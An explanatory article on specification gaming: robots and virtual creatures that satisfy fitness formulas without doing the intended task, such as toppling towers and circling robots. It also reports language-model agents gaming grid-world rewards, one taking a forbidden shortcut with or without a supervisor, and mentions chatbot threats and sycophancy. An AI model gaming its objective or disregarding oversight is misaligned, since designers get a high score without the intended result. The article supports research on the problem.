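# Specification gaming and emergent behaviour in simulated agents that learn to move or chase

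## How simulated agents are scored, and what counts as gaming the score

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but does not give the result its designer wanted. It is common among simulated agents, which are programs that control a body in a simulation and learn by trial and error to walk, steer, chase or hide. In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, tried to evolve virtual creatures that could cross open ground. He scored each one on its average speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds and hoped for clever limbs or a snake-like wriggle. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the creatures instead grew tall and rigid and fell over, which scored well because falling is fast and the formula rewarded speed from any source.

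Many researchers call specification gaming "reward hacking". It can happen because designers in this field do not write the behaviour themselves. They supply a body (or the parts for one), a physics simulator that computes how bodies move, collide and rub against surfaces, and a formula that turns what happened into a score. A learning procedure then searches for behaviour that gets a high score. The designer's goals can influence this search only through the score or the rules of the simulated world.

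### Two loops that learn from a score

Evolutionary algorithms work on a population of candidate agents. Each candidate has a genome, a list of numbers or some other small data structure that determines the agent's controller and sometimes its body shape. The algorithm runs every candidate in the simulator and scores it with a fitness function, the formula that decides which candidates reproduce. Lehman and colleagues suggest that an intuitive fitness function for a legged robot would be the distance it walks before it falls. The algorithm then selects high scorers as parents and discards most low scorers. It copies the parents' genomes, often mixing two of them, and mutates the copies by changing a few values at random. The offspring form the next generation, and the process repeats, sometimes for thousands of generations. The population improves because better-scoring genomes leave more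 copies, so no individual needs to learn during its life.

Reinforcement learning usually improves one agent. The agent's policy is the rule, nowadays mostly a neural network, that turns what it senses into what it does. At each time step the policy picks an action, and the simulator moves the world forward and returns a reward, which is a single number. This goes on until the episode (one trial of the task) ends because the agent has reached the goal, fallen over or run out of time. The algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions which brought more reward than expected become more likely, and it runs further episodes with the changed policy. The quantity it tries to raise is the expected total reward,

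J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t and T is the last step of the episode. Most versions also discount later rewards a little, so that early reward counts for more.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Rewarding progress in this way is called reward shaping. Without it, a robot that has never got a mug into the sink would have nothing to learn from. The drawback is that the robot can now earn reward without finishing the job.

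Both loops begin with near-random behaviour because the first genomes and the first network weights are random numbers. A simulated walker in its first episodes jerks its joints and collapses. It has no example of walking to copy, and the score can only rank what the agent has already tried. The search therefore can't progress until the agent happens to do something slightly better than collapsing, so it favours behaviours that are easy to produce by accident.

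Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a lamp, in an experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe. The textbook solution is to steer gently left and right, but many of the evolved robots instead reached the light by spinning in lopsided loops. The analysis showed that a very large share of the possible genomes produce spinning, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance that few genomes have. The same reasoning applies to loopholes. Exploiting one is often simpler than doing the intended task, so a blind search tends to find it sooner.

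The loops also make mostly small changes, so they can get stuck at local optima. A local optimum is behaviour that no small change improves, although a very different behaviour would score higher. For example, a walker that earns a little reward for staying upright and more for moving forward may learn to stand still. Each early attempt at a step tips it over and lowers its score, so the algorithm discards the changes that would lead to walking.

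Starting with a competent agent does not remove the problem. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on small grid worlds described in text. Because these models could already play tolerably, they settled on whatever earned reward locally before they had tried the better route. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not help, nor did more randomness in choosing actions, finer credit for individual moves, or larger models, up to 14 billion parameters.

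### Gaming, unfinished learning and valid surprises

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the definition with a simulated robot arm that had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Picking up the block and placing it is fairly hard, and the agent instead earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face. A fuller reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are easy to miss until someone has seen the flipped block.

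The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal condition that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022. A reward function is hackable when optimising it can lower the true reward, which would measure what the designer wants. In most projects nobody can compute the true reward, and a designer who could would train on it.

Toy worlds avoid this problem. In the grid worlds that Çağatan and Zhao used, the software computes both the reward the agent receives and a hidden score for the intended result. One world has a short route through a hazardous area, which the designers want agents to avoid whether or not a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, took the short route both with and without a supervisor. It averaged 28.09 on the reward and 13.39 on the hidden score, and the gap between them measures its specification gaming.

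Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a public list of examples and applies a stricter test. She includes a behaviour only if it is clearly a hack, not just a suboptimal solution. (The wording comes from the list's introduction, which an unofficial GitHub copy reproduces under the title *Goal Misgeneralisation*.) The test is needed because strange behaviour can have different causes, which call for different remedies.

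| | Score | Intended result | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | High | Missing | Change the score or the simulated world |
| Unfinished learning | Low, or still rising | Missing | Train longer, or search better |
| Valid but unexpected solution | High | Achieved by a route nobody foresaw | None needed |

Checking whether an odd behaviour raises or lowers the score helps distinguish gaming from unfinished learning. An agent that has not yet learned to walk loses points each time it falls, so further training under the same score tends to reduce the falling. An agent stuck in a local optimum may need a better search method, but the intended behaviour would still score higher. When an agent games the score, its odd behaviour earns points, so further training reinforces it.

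In one of the grid worlds, GPT-5-mini failed without gaming the score. The reward and the hidden score are the same number there, and it averaged about −34 when roughly 40 was possible. In one episode that Çağatan and Zhao inspected, it moved into lava, which earned it no reward, after misjudging its position as in line with the safe gap.

Lehman and colleagues put surprising but valid behaviours in a separate class, which they call legitimate solutions. In one experiment, digital organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients and were penalised for stepping off it. Their sensors could not detect the end of the trail, so the experimenters assumed that even the best organism would overshoot by one step. One run of evolution produced an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. The spinning light-seekers are also legitimate solutions. They reached the lamp, coped with higher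 motor speeds than the textbook design could, and got stuck in corners less often.

Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from gaming, such as the flipped Lego block, to valid surprises, such as Move 37, which startled Go experts when the program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. They add that there is no objective way to tell the two apart.

At least one case is classified differently across the catalogues. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish two tones. It worked, but only at the temperature of his laboratory and by exploiting quirks of that particular chip, including parts that were not connected to the main circuit. Lehman and colleagues count it as a valid solution. Krakovna lists it as gaming, on the ground that the goal was a *connected* circuit. The right classification depends on what Thompson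 wanted, which cannot be determined from the circuit's behaviour.

A good result can also mislead. In a grid world that tests whether an agent will let itself be switched off, the language model Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it had picked the item up. Someone has to check what the agent did, and if possible why, before assigning the case to any row of the table.

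Gaming can happen because the score is wrong, as with the Lego block. It can also happen when the score is reasonable but the simulated world permits something the designer thought was impossible, usually because of a bug. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases this way, into flawed training signals and broken constraints of the environment. The designer can fix a flawed signal by rewriting a formula, but a broken constraint requires someone to fix the simulator.

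### Where the cases come from

Most of the famous examples reached a wide audience through two collections. Until 2018, stories like that of Sims's creatures spread mainly by word of mouth, at conferences and in research groups. To compile one of the collections, Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on digital evolution researchers' mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and chose 32, representing the work of more than 50 people. The contributors of the chosen stories became co-authors of the paper.

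The organisers sorted the anecdotes into four categories:

- *Misspecified fitness functions*, where the formula asked for something other than what the experimenter had in mind. One evolutionary program had to repair faulty sorting software and made it return an empty list, which the test counted as sorted.
- *Unintended debugging*, where evolution exploited an unknown fault in software or hardware. An evolved player of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board won many games by moving absurdly far away, because its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board and crashed.
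- *Exceeded experimenter expectations*, which includes the step-counting organism.
- *Convergence with biology*, where evolution arrived at something that nature also uses, such as opposing pairs of muscles.

Most examples in the first two categories are specification gaming, while those in the third are mostly surprising but valid behaviour. No category covers agents that had not learned yet, such as a walker that collapses in the third generation, since an experimenter would have no story to submit about them.

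Krakovna opened her list in April 2018 with 30 examples, drawing on several earlier lists, and invited the public to submit more through a form. It held around 60 by April 2020 and has grown slowly since. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she puts the evidence at more than 70 empirical examples, and the unofficial GitHub copy of the list has roughly 70 entries, each with an intended goal, the behaviour and the misspecified goal. The copy's newest dated entries are from 2023, and few of them involve a moving body. They include threats from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, language models that agree too readily with their users, an optimiser that proposed unrealistic drug molecules, and an image generator that was asked for a number of tigers and produced the words "five tigers" instead of the animals.

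Some of these newer entries fit the definition loosely. Few people outside Microsoft can know exactly what the company rewarded when it trained the Bing chatbot, and without knowing the objective, nobody can show that the chatbot satisfied it. In the AI Impacts interview, Krakovna considers it a judgment call whether a language model's misbehaviour is gaming or a failure of capability. The older cases are much easier to classify because they involve a simulated body and a scoring formula of one or two lines.

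In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues, including Lehman, Krakovna and Jeff Clune, published a sequel to the 2018 collection. It presents 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly told by the scientists involved, from the work of more than 100 researchers. It also extends the range beyond evolution to reinforcement learning and language models. Most of the anecdotes are surprises that came up during research on something else, rather than results of tests staged to see whether a model would misbehave.

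We can't tell from these collections how often gaming happens, because their compilers asked for surprises and picked the best. They left out the thousands of runs that went as planned, as well as the dull failures. Lehman and colleagues write that a mismatch between intended and actual selection is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people, but we can't infer from this what fraction of experiments have that problem. A single well-documented case does show that gaming can happen under a score that a competent researcher thought adequate.

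Some of these cases are much better documented than others. Sims's creatures come from published work with surviving video. The five-in-a-row player competed in a university class in 1997, but the anecdote was not published until two decades later. Krakovna's list cites a comment on the forum Hacker News for an image classifier that guessed labels from where files were stored on a hard drive, and it gives the type of algorithm as "Unknown" for the entry on overpowered weapons in a space game. The 2018 paper relied on fact-checking and first-hand accounts because stories passed on by word of mouth are prone to error. But the experimenter's recollection is usually the only evidence that a result was a surprise. The paper also warns of hindsight bias, since readers who have had a loophole explained to them find it hard to believe that anyone could have missed it.

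To measure how often agents game the score, researchers have to fix the tasks in advance and count every run. Çağatan and Zhao did this with 100 episodes for each language model, but their figures apply only to nine small grid worlds. It is also unsettled whether more capable models game tests more often. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) compares several test suites for current language models. In two of them, more capable models generally game the tests more often, with exceptions for one developer's models in each suite. In a third, they do it less.

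## A small robot that learns to keep off the walls

In 1994 a small wheeled robot called Khepera drove smooth laps of a narrow corridor without touching the sides. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved its controller from random numbers in about two and a half days. Most people who evolved robot controllers at the time worked in simulation, but Floreano and Mondada ran every trial of every generation on the physical robot. Simulator bugs once let evolving video-game characters walk up walls. Khepera had no simulator to exploit, so any odd behaviour had to come from the score, the hardware or the surroundings.

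It is still the standard case of evolved wall avoidance, partly for that reason and partly because the whole objective fits on one line. Other groups borrowed the robot, the task or the formula, and Floreano later used Kheperas as predators and prey that evolved against each other. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) explains fitness to biologists with the same example of how fast and straight a robot moves and how often it hits things.

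### Eighty controllers and one robot

Khepera is a cylinder 55 mm across that weighs 70 g and has a wheel on each side. It has eight infrared sensors, six on one side of the body and two on the other, which detect objects within about 5 cm. The corridor formed a closed loop, about 80 by 50 cm on the outside and 8 to 12 cm wide, which left the robot 1 to 3 cm of clearance on either side.

The controller was a small neural network with one input for each sensor and two outputs that set the wheel speeds. The outputs also fed back into each other at the next step, which gave the network a very short memory. A genome listed the connection strengths and two thresholds, about twenty numbers in all.

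Each generation had 80 genomes, and a workstation tested them one after another on the same robot through a cable. Each genome controlled the robot for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds. The robot then moved at random for five seconds so that the next genome would not start in a good or bad position left by the previous one. A generation therefore took about 39 minutes, and 100 generations took about 65 hours. The algorithm recombined pairs of genomes with a probability of 0.1 and mutated each number in a genome with a probability of 0.2.

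### The three factors of the score

At every step the robot earned

Φ = V (1 − √Δv) (1 − i),

where V is the average speed of the two wheels regardless of direction, Δv is the difference between their speeds when direction counts, and i is the reading of whichever proximity sensor is most active. All three run from 0 to 1.

The formula multiplies its three factors, so the whole score is zero if any one of them is zero. A robot parked in the middle of the corridor does well on the other two factors but scores zero because V = 0. A robot spinning in place at full speed has V = 1, but its wheels turn in opposite directions, so Δv is also 1 and the second factor is zero. The third factor penalises hugging the walls, since a robot that pushes against a wall with its wheels running has a sensor reading near 1.

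A robot moving at 48 mm/s, with motors that can reach 80 mm/s, has V = 0.6. If it is driving almost straight, with Δv = 0.04, and the nearest wall gives i = 0.4, it scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.288. A score of 1 was unattainable in this corridor because some sensor nearly always detected a wall.

All three quantities come from the robot's own wheels and sensors. Floreano and Mondada chose them because a robot that can measure its own performance could in principle keep learning anywhere, without a camera or a person watching it. The drawback is that the formula does not include the robot's position.

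### The robots that drove in circles

The second factor was added to fix a problem. Mondada and Floreano report in *Evolution of neural control structures* that their preliminary experiments on a real robot used only V(1 − i), which seemed to describe fast driving away from obstacles perfectly well. Evolution produced robots that turned in circles slightly smaller than the largest open space in the maze. This was specification gaming, because the robots scored well by keeping their wheel speeds high and their sensor readings low, but they went nowhere.

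Mondada and Floreano then added a penalty for turning and tried several versions before they settled on the one with the square root. They don't explain why the others fell short. Some invented numbers show one way in which a milder penalty could fail:

| | V(1 − i) | V(1 − Δv)(1 − i) | V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling in an open space (V = 0.6, Δv = 0.25, i = 0.2) | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
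| Driving along the corridor (V = 0.6, Δv = 0.04, i = 0.4) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Circling scores higher than driving along the corridor under the original formula, and still scores slightly higher when the penalty is the plain difference in wheel speeds. Driving along the corridor scores higher only when the penalty is the square root of that difference, which turns a difference of 0.25 into a penalty of 0.5.

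### From spinning to smooth laps

In the first generations of the corridor experiment, most genomes made the robot rotate in place. The best made it creep straight ahead at about 2 mm/s, covering less than five centimetres in a lifetime. It could not yet tell a wall from an open passage, and whether it hit anything depended largely on where it started. These failures came from incomplete learning, and further evolution under the same formula corrected them.

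By about generation 50 the best robots drove complete laps, kept as straight as the corridor allowed and never bumped into walls or corners. After that only their speed increased. Floreano and Mondada let evolution continue to generation 200, but the best robots still peaked at 48 mm/s on clear stretches. (Their later papers put the cruising speed at 70% or three quarters of the maximum, rather than the 60% that these figures imply.)

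Floreano and Mondada attribute the robot's lower speed to its sensors and motors, which updated only every 300 milliseconds. At 80 mm/s the robot would travel 24 mm between readings, which is more than its clearance in the narrower parts of the corridor, so it would often hit a wall before detecting it. At 48 mm/s it travels about 14 mm. The faster robot would gain on the first factor of the formula but lose more on the third, so a designer who looked only at V might mistake the lower speed for a failure to learn.

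The robots also evolved a preferred direction of travel. Khepera's body is round, its wheels turn equally well both ways, and the formula gives the same score for either direction, but in every run the population soon settled on driving with the six-sensor side ahead. Robots that drove the other way got stuck in sharp corners or failed to detect that they were scraping along a wall, and their genomes disappeared within a few generations. The two rear sensors stayed in use, and the best robots changed course when something approached from behind. The designers had not asked for a preferred direction or a moderate cruising speed, but both helped the robot do what they wanted, so both count as valid surprises.

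Floreano and Mondada then tested some of the best controllers in conditions they had not evolved in. They added objects of different shapes, colours and textures, moved the robot into full sunlight and into rooms with other lamps, and loaded the controllers into other Kheperas, whose sensors responded slightly differently. The robots avoided every object in all these tests. This shows that the controllers did not depend on one robot or one set of walls, but the paper doesn't report the number of trials, so the failure rate can't be estimated.

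### How much the corridor specified

The formula does not reward laps, distance from the starting point or visits to new places. A robot that shuttled up and down one straight stretch could also drive fast, straight and clear of the walls, losing points only while turning round. Floreano and Mondada's corridor was not much wider than the robot, so carrying on was easier than turning round, and because the corridor was a loop, carrying on produced laps. The designers had therefore specified part of the behaviour through the layout of the polystyrene walls.

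In *Nature versus Nurture in Evolutionary Computation*, Wales, Wells and Meeden evolved simulated Khepera robots in labyrinths, rewarding fast, straight motion and subtracting points for collisions. Robots that evolved in a labyrinth with only right-angled bends often turned around at the first or second bend, drove back to the previous one and turned around again, so they spent the trial in a single straight section. Robots that evolved under the same scoring in a labyrinth with bends of many angles did well in all three test labyrinths. Wales and colleagues suggest that the varied bends forced robots to keep monitoring their sensors during a turn, whereas robots that had met only right angles could turn blindly.

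Wales and colleagues also tried the obvious fix of scoring the area the robot covered. They divided the floor into squares half as wide as the robot and counted the squares it visited. Some robots then weaved from side to side to touch as many squares as possible, and others stayed close to the walls and moved too slowly to finish the course.

In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), Floreano and Mondada relied more on the environment and less on the scoring formula to specify the behaviour. They removed the straightness factor and went back to V(1 − i), although they knew that a robot could now score reasonably well by spinning far from the walls. They placed Khepera in an open arena and gave it a simulated battery that ran down after 50 steps. A black patch under a lamp in one corner recharged the battery instantly. A life could last up to 150 steps, and the algorithm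 divided each robot's total score by 150 however long it had lived. A robot that never recharged could therefore earn at most a third of the maximum.

After ten days and 240 generations, the best robot crossed the arena in long, nearly straight runs. It returned to the charger when about a tenth of its battery was left and moved off again immediately, since it scored nothing while on the patch. The formula had no term for the charger or for driving straight. This robot also ran at nearly full speed, and mostly backwards, even though its controller updated only every 380 milliseconds. The earlier robots had driven at moderate speed with the six-sensor side in front, which seems to have depended on the narrow corridor as well as on the robot's body. But the second experiment also used a different formula and a larger network, which may explain some of the difference.

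### Noise and brittle solutions

A physical robot never repeats a trial exactly. Its sensors fluctuate, its wheels slip and the light changes, so a controller that works only by coincidence tends to fail the next time. Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics researcher, tested in simulation whether artificial noise has the same effect. He presented *Evolution of Corridor Following Behavior in a Noisy World* (1994) at the same conference where Floreano and Mondada presented their corridor robot. He used genetic programming, which evolves small computer programs instead of network weights, to steer a simulated vehicle down a corridor without collisions, and he added random errors to both the distance sensors and the steering.

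In a simulation without such errors, a program can get round a bend because it reads exactly the same distance at the same spot in every trial. It has not learned to follow corridors in general, and a small disturbance would make it crash. Noise exposes this weakness during the fitness test, so the program leaves fewer descendants. Reynolds found that noise discouraged brittle strategies and led to controllers that tolerated errors.

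The amount of noise in a simulator affects how well a controller's behaviour carries over to a real robot. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey built a simulator from careful measurements of a Khepera robot and evolved obstacle avoidance in it with no noise, with the noise they had measured, and with twice that much. They ran five evolutions at each level and tested the results on a real Khepera. The match between simulated and real behaviour varied with the noise level and was very good when the noise was realistic, although the researchers judged the match themselves by watching. They also note that Khepera is easier to simulate than most robots. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) report in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that differences between simulators and the world still hamper robots trained in simulation.

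However, noise does not fix a faulty score. The robots that drove in circles under V(1 − i) evolved on real hardware, which is naturally noisy. Circling in an open space works from many starting points and with imprecise sensors, so noisy trials did not select against it.

### Braitenberg's vehicle and the robots that looped

Floreano and Mondada also compared their evolved controller with a textbook design. In his book *Vehicles* (1984), the neurophysiologist Valentino Braitenberg imagined simple carts whose sensors drive their wheels directly. To seek light, a cart needs only a wire from each light sensor to the opposite wheel. A lamp on the left then speeds up the right wheel, which turns the cart towards the lamp. In a cart that avoids obstacles, each proximity sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side and slows the opposite one, which turns the cart away from the wall.

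On Khepera this wiring worked smoothly except in tight corners. When matching left and right sensors are equally active, the signals to each wheel cancel out and the robot stops. The evolved network had a similar pattern of connections, but its outputs also depended on how the wheels had just been moving, so the same symmetrical reading could lead to different responses. The evolved robot never got stuck in the difficult places where Mondada and Floreano tested it.

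*Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002), the experiment whose robots spun towards a lamp, also compared evolved controllers with the light-seeking version of Braitenberg's design. Eight physical robots shared a pen of 130 by 200 cm with a lamp in the middle. Each controller consisted of four whole numbers, and its only information about the light was which of two sensors was receiving more. The robots evolved without a central computer. The more often a robot had recently reached the lamp, the more frequently it broadcast its numbers to its neighbours by infrared, and the less likely it was to accept theirs. After each arrival, a built-in routine drove the robot back to a random place at the edge of the pen.

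Looping was a legitimate solution here, unlike the circling of the Kheperas, which were meant to travel. In six 140-minute runs, the evolved robots came to reach the lamp more often than robots with the best hand-tuned version of Braitenberg's design. A statistical test gave a 93.5% probability that evolution had really done better, a little below the usual threshold of 95%. Many runs converged on looping, while in others the robots corrected their heading with short reversing arcs or drove to the lamp entirely in reverse.

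Slow sensors may again be part of the reason. At high speed the hand-tuned robot travelled too far before it registered that the brighter side had changed, so Watson and colleagues had to run it below the motors' top speed. The looping robots went faster. Watson and colleagues also suggested that looping copes better with other robots in the way and with small differences between robots. In 2002 they described these explanations as hypotheses that still needed investigation, along with the one about the large share of genomes that produce spinning. Lehman and colleagues' 2018 account, which Watson co-authored, presents most of them as findings. The evidence that the evolved robots reached the lamp more often is better than the evidence for any one explanation of why.

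## Virtual creatures that fall over instead of walking

Khepera's genome described only a controller, so mutations could not change the robot's body. In 1994, the year of the corridor experiment, Karl Sims let evolution design both the bodies and the controllers of simulated creatures. The first creatures he bred for speed on land were the tall, rigid ones that fell over. The four-minute video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows the swimmers, walkers and jumpers that eventually succeeded. Another video shows some of the cheats as "bloopers".

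### Bodies and brains grown from one graph

A creature in Sims's system was a set of rectangular blocks connected by joints. Its genome was a directed graph, a set of nodes with arrows between them. Each node described one kind of block, including its dimensions, the type of joint attaching it to its parent block and how far that joint could bend. Each arrow was an instruction to attach another block at a given position, angle and scale. The program built the creature by starting at a root node and following the arrows. An arrow from a node back to itself produced a chain of similar blocks, like a tail, and two arrows from a body node to the same leg node produced two legs.

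The same graph also generated the controller. Each node contained a smaller graph of sensors, neurons and effectors for its block. The sensors measured joint angles and contact, the neurons did simple operations such as adding, comparing or generating a wave, and the effectors applied force at the joints. If the outer graph produced four flippers, each flipper had its own copy of the circuit that moved it. A single mutation could therefore change the size of a limb, the way it moved or the number of limbs.

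A population usually had 300 creatures, and the first ones came from random graphs. The program simulated each creature for about ten seconds, kept the best fifth and filled the other 240 places with their offspring. About 40% of the offspring were mutated copies of one parent, and the rest combined the graphs of two. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations, and 100 generations took around three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors.

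### Why falling scored well

Sims used "walking" to mean any way of moving across land. He scored each creature on its speed, ignoring vertical movement. A creature could therefore score by falling over, since this also moves its body sideways, but not by bouncing on the spot.

Consider a uniform tower of height h whose base stays in place as it falls. While the tower is upright, its centre of mass is h/2 above the base. Once it lies flat, its centre of mass is near the ground and h/2 to one side. Over a test of ten seconds its average speed is

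v = (h/2) / 10 = h/20 metres per second, with h in metres.

A two-metre tower that falls over averages 0.1 m/s, and a four-metre tower averages 0.2 m/s. A taller tower always scores better, as long as it lands before the test ends. A creature that somersaults after landing moves its centre of mass even further.

A competent walker would easily beat these speeds, but evolution starts with creatures built from random graphs, whose limbs are uncoordinated. Such a creature would have to cover a metre in ten seconds to match the two-metre tower. The tower needs no coordination. Its height depends on a few numbers in the genome, and every small increase in height improves the score. Sims's mutations may have sped this up, because they scaled each change to the size of the number they altered, so a long block could lengthen in larger steps than a short one.

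Because this was specification gaming, more generations under the same score would have produced taller towers.

The same thing happened in at least one independent project. *Genetic Robots*, a hobbyist's account of evolving simulated machines, reports that the first result was a tall stick that fell over. The hobbyist thought the main harm was that more interesting machines that started out slow could hardly survive in competition with the cheats.

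### Letting the creatures settle first

Sims changed the start of the test without changing the formula. He first ran the simulation with no friction and no muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. Then he switched both on and started measuring speed.

A toppling tower travels only if friction holds its base in place. A frictionless floor can push up but not sideways, so the centre of mass drops straight down and the base slides one way as the top falls the other. With its muscles off, the creature can't add energy. By the time scoring starts, a creature that can't stand unaided has already fallen and lost the energy of its starting height without travelling.

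Ignoring the first seconds of the test would have been a weaker fix, since a creature could still be rolling when scoring began. Penalizing height would have counted against long-legged walkers as well as towers. In *Genetic Robots*, patching the goals one by one led to other kinds of cheating, and the author later recommended ignoring the first part of a machine's life.

Sims's repair would not stop a body that can stand steadily without using its muscles. Such a body would keep its height through the settling phase and could still push itself over once its muscles turn on. Sims reported no such creature, perhaps because a tower that has to stand steadily and then topple is harder to evolve than one that just falls.

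With the settling phase in place, evolution produced a surprising number of simple creatures that shuffled or hobbled quite fast. Some moved like lizards, using the corners of their blocks. Others rocked forward by waving an appendage in the air, pulled themselves along like inchworms, crawled on leg-like limbs, or bounded by raising and lowering a pair of arms. Few of these movements look like walking, but they count as valid solutions because Sims had asked for any movement over land.

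He took similar precautions with his swimmers. He scored them on their greatest distance from the starting point, so swimming in circles did not pay, and gave more weight to speed late in the test, so a single push at the start was not enough. (Some swimmers and jumpers exploited errors in the simulated physics, which no change to the starting posture could prevent.)

### Krčah's jumpers

In *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (2008), Peter Krčah of Charles University in Prague described a similar system that used a different simulator and also grew bodies and neural networks from graphs. He compared evolutionary algorithms on walking, jumping, swimming and following a light by counting how many tests each needed to reach a winning score he had set for the task. He ran each configuration 30 times for 100 generations. This kind of comparison can't distinguish a creature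 that jumps from one that reaches the winning score in some other way, so the result depends heavily on how the program measures a jump.

Lehman and colleagues describe two measures that Krčah tried. The first was the greatest height the creature's centre of mass reached during the test. Selecting for this height produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well without moving. The measure added the creature's standing height to its jump, and standing height was much easier to evolve. If the 15 cm jumper's mass was spread evenly over its height, its centre of mass started at 7.5 cm and rose to about 14.5 cm. A motionless tower 29 cm tall with evenly spread mass would score the same.

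Krčah's second measure followed the block closest to the ground at the start and recorded the greatest height it reached. A static tower now scored nothing, since its lowest block never left the floor. But some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. When Krčah watched them, he saw that instead of jumping, they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air as the body turned over.

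The second measure worked only if the block that started lowest stayed lowest. This is true when a creature jumps upright or a tower stands still, but a somersault makes the lowest block the highest. The score then depended mainly on the length of the pole, so tall bodies had an advantage again.

The heavy head helps the pole turn upside down because, with most of the weight at the top, the centre of mass drops almost the full length of the pole. This releases far more energy than it takes to lift the light foot. A uniform pole's centre of mass would end at the same height as it began, so any energy lost on landing would leave the pole short of vertical.

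The table shows how each measure scores the three kinds of creature, using partly invented numbers in centimetres. The last column gives a third measure that avoids both loopholes.

| | Highest point of the centre of mass | Highest point of the block that started lowest | Rise of the centre of mass above its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall, leaping 7 cm | 14.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Uniform tower, 40 cm tall, motionless | 20 | 0 | 0 |
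| Pole with a heavy head, 70 cm tall, turning over | 60 | 70 | 0 |

A more recent jumping task uses something close to the third measure. *Generative Evolutionary Design of Voxel-Based Soft Robots with Provable Optimality* (2026) gives the reward for the jumping task in Evolution Gym, a standard set of tests for simulated soft robots, as

R = 10 Δp_y − 5 |Δp_x|,

where Δp_y is the robot's upward movement and Δp_x its sideways movement. A motionless tower earns nothing, and a toppling pole loses reward both for dropping and for drifting.

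This formula may also have a weakness. If the robot receives the reward at every step for its movement in that step, rises and falls cancel out over an episode. Without discounting, a robot that leapt and landed would earn no net reward for the leap, while one that stretched upwards and stayed there would keep its reward.

### Why evolving the body adds cheap solutions

Sims's speed score and both of Krčah's jumping measures could reward a creature for being tall. If all the candidates have the same body, they start at the same height, so none can score higher by being taller, even if the formula rewards height. Once the body can evolve, height varies between candidates and the algorithm can select for it. The same applies to weight, length, number of joints and anything else about the body that affects the score.

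Changes to the body can also raise a creature's score without any new skill. Krčah's towers scored well without doing anything, unlike the Kheperas that gamed V(1 − i), which had to drive in circles.

Another difficulty is that a new body usually inherits a controller that evolved for the old one. In *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, Mertan and Cheney (2025) found that evolving the bodies and controllers of simulated soft robots together can undervalue offspring with newly mutated bodies, so the search misses bodies that would have done well with a suitable controller. The robots were made of small cells. A tower that scores by falling avoids this problem because it doesn't need a controller. This probably gives passive tricks an extra advantage over walking when bodies evolve, although Mertan and Cheney's experiments were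 not about cheating.

Evolved bodies can have odd features that don't improve their score. Some of Krčah's swimmers had a tiny fin on the back that looked carefully placed but had no obvious use. Lehman and colleagues explain that his mutations could shrink a body part but never remove it. The fin began as a large block, and when it got in the way, evolution shrank it to the minimum size and moved it to where it did least harm.

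### Evolved bodies since 2024

Falling over is a much less successful strategy in recent systems, mainly because many of them use reinforcement learning to train a controller for each body before comparing the bodies. Sims's creatures did not learn during their lives, so a promising body with a poor controller scored badly.

In *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026) trained controllers for 100 bodies that an earlier project had evolved. After standard training, the bodies that had evolved on flat ground averaged roughly 2.4 m/s in episodes of up to 20 seconds. A falling tower h metres tall averages h/40 m/s over 20 seconds, so it would have to be nearly 100 metres tall to match that speed.

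A direct way to check whether a virtual creature is falling rather than walking is to measure how far it gets when its muscles don't change length. *Beyond Task Reward* (Zhang, 2026) ran this check on 119 bodies in Evolution Gym by holding every artificial muscle at one constant length, after searching for the length that scored best. On flat ground the median score was 0.06, compared with 6.81 for the trained controllers. On a descending staircase, where falling might be expected to help, it was 0.05, compared with 3.62. The typical body was therefore not getting its score by falling. But the bodies had to fit in a five-by-five grid, so evolution could not have built a tall tower, and the median could hide a few bodies that did score by falling.

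Evolution still meets the objective with simpler bodies than the designers hoped for. In *Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots*, Li, Kong and Kriegman (2024) evolved soft bodies with jointed internal skeletons while a shared controller learned to move them all. They rewarded the distance covered in ten seconds. On flat ground, evolution produced fast snakes with two joints, the fewest the rules allowed, and had not produced legs after 100 generations.

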